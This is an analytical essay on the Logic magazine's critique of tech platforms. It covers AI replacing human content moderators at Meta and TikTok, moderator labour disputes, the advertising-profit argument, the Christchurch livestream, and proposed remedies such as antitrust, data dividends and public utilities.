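Gillespie headed the passage on software "The Robots Aren't Coming", but by 2026 software was doing much of this work. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has begun testing moderation tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report that AI handled half of Meta's review tasks in June and that the company wanted to reach 90 percent by the end of the year. The headline refers to staff, but the figures are for tasks. If the total number of tasks stayed the same, people would have a fifth as many as in June, though the remaining ones might well be the slowest.

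Meta (2026) has announced that it will rely less on outside moderation companies as its AI systems prove consistently better than its current methods. It reports that one system cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by a modest 7 percent. The change in language coverage is larger, from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98 percent of people online. A language model can also, in principle, read a post together with the conversation around it. These abilities weaken two of Gillespie's reasons for relying on people, local knowledge and context, but they don't answer the argument that people ought to make these decisions even if software can.

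TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them with automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). That percentage is a poor measure of accuracy, because it leaves out harmful videos that nobody noticed and would rise if the software deleted millions of harmless ones. The remaining 3 percent could still be as many as 5.6 million videos in three months, or about 62,000 a day. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses. A former Meta trainer makes a similar case about children's safety in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026). Both know the work at first hand, but neither is neutral about whether it should continue.

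Taylor's argument has to account for recent layoffs of human moderators. In 2018, a sceptic could assume that contractors were behind any impressive claim about automated moderation, but in 2026 platforms are cutting those jobs. TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In Barcelona, the outsourcing firm Telus dismissed 2,062 people who had moderated for Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Beyond moderation, *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025) cites several scholars who argue that industry has adopted automation much faster since the start of the pandemic.

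Some of the work has moved rather than disappeared, however. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the two companies are relying on AI while shifting part of the activity away from Ireland and Spain. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites research by the consultancy Forrester that closely fits Taylor's suspicions. Forrester says that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and it expects companies to quietly reverse half of those layoffs, offshore or at lower pay. The second figure is a forecast covering many industries, so it can't show how many moderators will get their jobs back.

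Moderators have become more willing to fight their employers, with mixed results. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In 2024 a psychiatrist assessing former moderators for a lawsuit against Meta in Kenya diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. People who join a lawsuit aren't a random sample, so the diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among all moderators, but they make it hard to blame the harm on the fragility of a few people.

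The dispute in Barcelona is about pay and the right to complain. More than half of the dismissed workers had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin, and a small union, FIST, is asking a court to cancel the layoffs as retaliation. The Straits Times also reports that Telus attributed the layoffs to the end of its contract with Meta, and that the main unions had agreed to the redundancy package. The lost contract is enough to explain the layoffs unless the union can show that the complaints had something to do with losing it.

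People also work behind the new systems at an earlier stage, labeling examples and rating a model's answers so that developers can train it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Google workers and an advocacy group, describes American data workers with low wages, unpaid training time, unclear performance measures and no mental health protections. The union has an interest in finding such problems, though the report also records that workers value the flexibility. Much of this resembles Gillespie's account of moderators in 2018. Some of the data workers are also training AI to automate jobs.

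Old-fashioned fauxtomation also survives. *AI's AURA* (Vora and Atanasoski, 2026) describes the humanoid robots that served cocktails at a Tesla event in October 2024, which turned out to be partly controlled by remote human operators. Such a robot needs a person the whole time it is pouring drinks, whereas a trained model can apply what it learned from a data worker's judgements to millions of posts without going back to the worker. The model's automation is therefore real, even though it depends on people's work.

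## Why did the magazine blame ownership and profit, and does the argument hold?

Several of Logic's writers traced the harms they described to the way technology companies make money. None of them set out the whole argument in one place, but their articles fit together roughly like this:

1. A platform gets most of its income from advertisers, who pay for people's attention and for data about them.
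2. Its owners therefore design it to hold attention and collect data.
3. They have little reason to stop a harm that earns money or costs them almost nothing to ignore.
4. Technical repair alone therefore won't end such harms, because the people who would have to order the repairs have little reason to do so.

Repairs could help even if the conclusion is true. The magazine's writers disagreed about whether the solution is new owners, new laws or just more embarrassment, and the conclusion doesn't settle that question.

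### From advertising to harm

Search engines are the main example of the first step. Logic introduced "Engine Failure", its interview with Safiya Noble and Sarah T. Roberts, as an exchange about how Silicon Valley "organizes information to maximize profit". Noble later made the same case to the British Parliament's Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies. In its *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), she said that the public thinks of platforms as a kind of commons, although companies design them around "their clients who pay".

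According to CUNY Graduate Center's summary, Noble explained in "Engine Failure" that Google ranks pages much as academics count citations, placing a page higher the more other sites link to it. But a link doesn't show whether its creator agrees with the page. Pornography companies exploited this by running thousands of sites that linked to one another, and they also bought keywords. For years, a search for "black girls" or "asian girls" returned pornography.

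Money and engineering both contributed to that result. Companies with a budget could buy keywords and build networks of sites, but a non-commercial search engine that counted links would have been just as easy to fool. Noble also mentions that after the 2016 election, Google returned results saying Trump had won the popular vote, and Google had nothing obvious to gain from that. Profit better explains why Google was slow to fix the original error than why the error occurred, since the girls and women whom the results degraded weren't the ones paying Google.

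Another of Noble's examples is weaker. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, told the FBI that he typed "black on white crime" into Google after reading about the killing of Trayvon Martin. Noble argues that the results led Roof to white supremacist sites. But KIOS (2017), a public radio station, reported that nobody can know what Roof saw, partly because Google keeps the details of its algorithm secret.

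In the second step of the argument, Goerzen and Coleman say that platforms funded by advertising try to maximise engagement (clicks, shares and time spent), so their algorithms favour posts that people click and share even when those posts do harm. K. Sabeel Rahman, the law professor who wrote on monopolies for "Scale", said much the same about Facebook in testimony to Congress in 2020.

Platforms may be worse at influencing people than this suggests. Schneier on Security's *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt* (2024) describes data as a stand-in for influence. Companies can easily count data, but hardly anyone can measure whether an advertisement changed somebody's mind. The second step of the argument still holds, because platforms have a reason to collect data as long as advertisers believe it helps them influence people. But Rahman's claim that small changes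 in search rankings could "swing many elections" needs much more evidence.

Roberts gave the Lords committee the best evidence for the third step. Roberts said companies regard content moderation as a cost and keep looking for cheaper places to do it. Some moderators in the Philippines started with about 32 seconds for each decision and later had 10 to 15, so they had to make two to three times as many decisions for the same pay. Their employer warned that the contract would otherwise go to India.

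Roberts thinks platforms built up moderation mainly to protect their brands. If so, a company would act faster on posts that embarrass its advertisers than on posts that hurt people its advertisers never think about. It also means the profit motive sometimes reduces harm. YouTube shares advertising revenue with people who make popular videos, and Roberts told the committee that the company had stopped paying some producers of racist and homophobic material.

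### Christchurch and the "foundational vulnerability"

Stamos's distinction between break-ins and abuse leads to the fourth step, because a security team can't patch software that is working as intended. Goerzen and Coleman's main case is the March 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a white supremacist killed 51 people. The gunman livestreamed the first 17 minutes on Facebook and advertised the stream on 8chan, a message board popular with white supremacists.

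The gunman put spaces in the link on 8chan, so followers had to reassemble it by hand and Facebook couldn't easily see where they were coming from. Goerzen and Coleman speculate about two other tricks, which also didn't require breaking into anything. The gunman talked for a while before attacking, which may have led moderators to set the video aside, and the head-mounted camera may have made the footage look like a video game to Facebook's software.

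Goerzen and Coleman conclude that in many cases "the business model itself might be the foundational vulnerability". They add that companies don't pay their security researchers to find faults of that kind.

Christchurch is an awkward example of this, though. Facebook had a strong commercial reason to stop the stream, because no advertiser wants to appear beside a massacre. The business model mattered earlier, if at all, when Facebook chose to let almost anyone broadcast instantly to a huge audience. A charity that offered the same feature would have been just as exposed. Sensational posts that keep people scrolling are a much better example.

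8chan relied on Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from floods of hostile traffic. After the attack, Patrick Gray, a security researcher and podcaster, said that Cloudflare should drop the site. Stamos hesitated because he wanted companies to have standards for judging the intent behind content where the law gave no clear guidance. Cloudflare cut ties only after two more shootings linked to 8chan and much public pressure.

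Cloudflare wasn't selling anyone's attention, so the first two steps of the argument don't apply to it. The third does, because protecting 8chan did Cloudflare little harm until public pressure made it damaging. The company then stopped protecting the site without a change of owners.

### What the writers wanted to do about it

In *The New Octopus*, Rahman draws on Louis Brandeis, the American lawyer who campaigned against monopolies a century ago and later joined the Supreme Court. Rahman argues that the danger is power that nobody can check, rather than size itself. Even a well-meaning monopoly is a threat if the public's only protection is the goodwill of its chief executive.

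Rahman distinguishes three forms of this power. Amazon controls how goods reach people, Google controls what people find, and the makers of scoring systems influence who gets a job or bail. Independent overseers inside companies could check this power, and so could government agencies that audit algorithms. But Rahman doubts these "managerial" remedies because they depend on the overseers' skill and independence, and the industry will usually be well ahead of them. The Oversight Board that Facebook set up in 2020 reviews particular moderation decisions but has no authority over how the company makes money.

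Rahman therefore also proposes structural limits. The government could forbid companies to collect some kinds of data, or tax data so that they collect less of it. It could stop Amazon from selling its own products in the marketplace it runs, or break up large companies. It could also offer a "public option", a state-run service that competes with private ones. Rahman thinks publicly owned search engines and social media are possible but less likely than public broadband.

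Tarnoff (2018) goes further in *The Data Is Ours!* and wants the law to declare all data collected in a country the common property of its residents, because people produce data together and most of it becomes valuable only in combination. Companies could still collect and analyse it under democratic rules, much as oil companies extract oil that a government owns. They would pay part of their data revenue, in cash or shares, into a public investment fund, which would pay everyone a dividend. Alaska has paid a dividend from oil money since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year in the period before the essay.

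Tarnoff admits that data revenue is hard to measure. A Boeing 787 can produce more than half a terabyte of data on one flight, but nobody knows how much of Boeing's income comes from that data. A levy on advertising would also raise less than the comparison with Alaska suggests. Facebook and Google's parent company together took in about $193 billion worldwide in 2018, and a 10 percent levy on all of it would have come to about $59 for each person in the United States. Both companies have grown a great deal since, but not nearly enough to raise that to $1,000. A large dividend would need money from companies like Boeing, whose data revenue is the hardest to calculate.

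In *The People's Utility*, Devin Kennedy suggests treating platforms and internet providers as utilities, like water or electricity, and running them outside the market under democratic control. The idea is older than the internet. In the 1960s, users at many terminals could share one room-sized computer, and in 1964 Martin Greenberger, a professor at MIT's business school, proposed a national computing utility under public oversight. Greenberger wanted it to serve banks and businesses, but Kennedy prefers the radicals who tried to use shared computers to help their neighbours.

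Goerzen and Coleman put their faith in outsiders who are willing to be confrontational. The L0pht, a 1990s hacker group, had the motto of making "the theoretical practical", and Goerzen and Coleman see the same spirit in more recent work. In 2016 ProPublica showed that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting to keep certain groups from seeing housing ads. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and colleagues reverse-engineered DNA-testing software used in criminal trials and found that it was prone to false positives. Such campaigns work without a new law by making a harm harder to ignore, but only if the company cares about its reputation.

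The magazine also suggested resistance by individuals. Logic described "Monkeywrenching the Machine", in the "Justice" issue, as "a handy guide to algorithmic resistance". *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, a paper by the makers of AdNauseam, explains one tool of this general kind. AdNauseam is a browser extension that hides advertisements and also pretends to click on them, which confuses trackers and makes the data they gather less valuable. A few thousand people using it would hardly affect an advertising company's income. It also doesn't help people whom the state scores or investigates, because a defendant has no control over the software a court uses.

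### Where the remedies conflict

Rahman and Tarnoff both want companies to pay for using data, but Rahman's tax succeeds if companies collect less, while Tarnoff's dividend grows as they collect more. Tarnoff says some data should be off limits, but once every voter gets a yearly cheque from data collection, a politician who wants to restrict it will have to explain why the cheque is shrinking.

The arguments for antitrust and public ownership also diverge. In his 2022 book *Internet for the People*, Tarnoff rejects a "more competitive or more rule-bound version of privatization" (quoted in The WELL's *Ben Tarnoff*). If the trouble is that companies compete for attention, ten smaller Facebooks might compete for it even harder. Rahman would reply that a small company at least can't hold its users captive. *From Private Bads to Public Goods* offers a compromise that combines break-ups with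 utility rules. Large platforms would have to serve everyone on fair terms, charge fair prices and let competing services connect to them.

Utilities traditionally have to serve all lawful customers, which creates a problem for Goerzen and Coleman. An electricity company can't cut off a house because of its owner's opinions. If Cloudflare were a utility on those terms, the campaign to make it drop 8chan would have been asking it to break the law. Anyone who wants platforms to be utilities has to decide whether they may turn people away, and on whose authority.

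### Objections to the argument

The magazine's own reporting includes a counterexample, since a government ran robodebt without advertisers or shareholders. The argument covers robodebt only if "profit" is broadened, much as "owns" was in "Flying Blind", to include saving money at the expense of people who can't easily fight back. But then the argument applies to governments as well as private owners, so it gives no reason to expect public ownership to fix the problem.

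Robodebt is an even bigger problem for Tarnoff's argument. The Australian government already had the tax and welfare records, and it used them against the people they described. Tarnoff concedes that an authoritarian state could also use the tools of democratic planning, and mentions China's plans for a social credit system. Tarnoff proposes democratic control as the safeguard, but Australia was a democracy throughout robodebt.

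Nicholas Carr raised a similar worry in 2018 in Rough Type's *I am a data factory (and so are you)*, a reply to a version of Tarnoff's argument in The Guardian. He warned against "trading a surveillance economy for a surveillance state". He also thought the comparison with mining was wrong because people, unlike oil sitting in the ground, produce data by what they do all day. Platforms design their software to make people do more of it, and a change of owner would leave that software in place.

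Pistor (2020), in *Preventing Data Authoritarianism*, likewise calls it a "false pretense" that data is a resource like oil, and blames governments along with a few powerful companies. Cohen (2025), in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, describes critics who are divided in the same way, with some fearing that networked technology strengthens the state and others fearing the dominance of the platforms. Tarnoff's best reply is that public ownership was never meant to be sufficient. He closes the essay by saying that the outcome depends on "who owns the machines, and how they're used". That is reasonable, but it makes much of the argument depend on how the machines are used, and Tarnoff says far less about that than about ownership.

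Public ownership wouldn't settle what to moderate either. In "Engine Failure", Roberts gave two examples of countries making technology companies obey them. France threatened to shut out Yahoo in 2000 unless it stopped people from selling Nazi memorabilia on its auction site, and Turkey required Facebook to remove material related to the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed Kurdish group. Governments could use the same power to protect people from Nazis or to silence a minority's politics. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech would probably prevent a state-run platform from removing a lot of hateful but lawful posts.

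Kennedy's proposal also faces a historical objection. The law article *The Network Utility* (2011) recounts how American regulators in the 1960s kept data processing separate from the telephone system and left it largely unregulated. It concludes that forty years of spectacular growth showed they were wise. But growth is a poor answer to complaints about harassment and surveillance. The early data services also depended on a regulated telephone network, so the history supports utility rules for the wires better than it supports leaving everything to the market.

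Technical fixes have a better record than the magazine sometimes implies. When the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues at The Markup, a news site, found a Google tool producing pornographic results, Google removed the results and said its filters hadn't worked "as intended". The hackers of the 1990s also got Microsoft to take security seriously while it remained a very profitable private company.

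Noble told Angwin that journalists and scholars were doing this moral work for the companies "for zero compensation". That is a fair complaint, and it suggests that the repairs depended on outside pressure. Google acted after reporters called, and Microsoft after hackers had humiliated it in public. Engineers could fix these problems fairly readily once outsiders gave their employers a reason. The evidence therefore favours the modest structural critique, that companies neglect harms that don't hurt them, over the stronger claim that only new owners can end those harms.

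Some repairs still fall short because a company has misunderstood the harm. Another Logic article, extracted in a Hugging Face dataset, describes how Facebook began in 2017 to fight the posting of sexual photographs without consent. Victims sent their pictures to the company, which made a digital fingerprint of each one so that software could recognise copies. Changing the background could defeat the match. A better matching algorithm would solve that problem, but victims would still not learn whether anyone had tried to post the picture again, and the deletions would still leave them without evidence for a court.

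### What happened when governments and communities tried

American courts have tested the antitrust part of Rahman's programme, with mixed results. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department wanted the company to sell its browser, Chrome. In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, found in April 2025 that Google also held illegal monopolies in parts of the technology behind online advertising.

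Meta won its case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had failed to prove that the company was a monopolist, largely because people could just as easily spend their time on TikTok or YouTube. The commission appealed in January 2026, as Google did in the search case, so appeals courts may still change both rulings.

Neither outcome would do much to satisfy someone who blames the advertising business itself. Google's competitors may get more data about what people search for, which would help competition but not privacy. Boasberg's reasoning is an even bigger problem for advocates of break-ups, because if Meta, TikTok and YouTube already compete fiercely for attention, competition hasn't ended the practices the magazine complained about.

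The European Union has gone further with regulation. de Streel (2026) finds that the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act share several core features of public utility law, although nobody designed them as such, and may be an early form of it. Both acts leave the platforms privately owned, so they are closer to Rahman's "managerial" remedies than to what Kennedy or Tarnoff wanted.

Public ownership has worked for broadband. According to Logic's report on Chattanooga, the city's public broadband service had a larger market share than its four private competitors combined. But a broadband provider doesn't have to rank posts or decide which to delete, so this success doesn't show that a public social network would do as well.

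Kennedy's own example is a little closer. In August 1973 a group of artists and engineers in San Francisco started Community Memory, a digital noticeboard that people used at a terminal in a Berkeley record shop. Anyone could type "ADD" to post a message or "FIND" to look for one, and the terminal printed out the replies. People arranged carpools, bands advertised concerts and poets published verse. Nobody sold users' data, but the noticeboard was also tiny, so it never had the problems of size that Gillespie described.

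Wikipedia is a harder test because it is enormous, carries no advertising and belongs to a non-profit, the Wikimedia Foundation. It has shown that volunteers and donors can sustain a major website without selling anyone's attention. Yet some of its editors still abused each other, and the foundation needed an anti-harassment team, on which Caroline Sinders worked.
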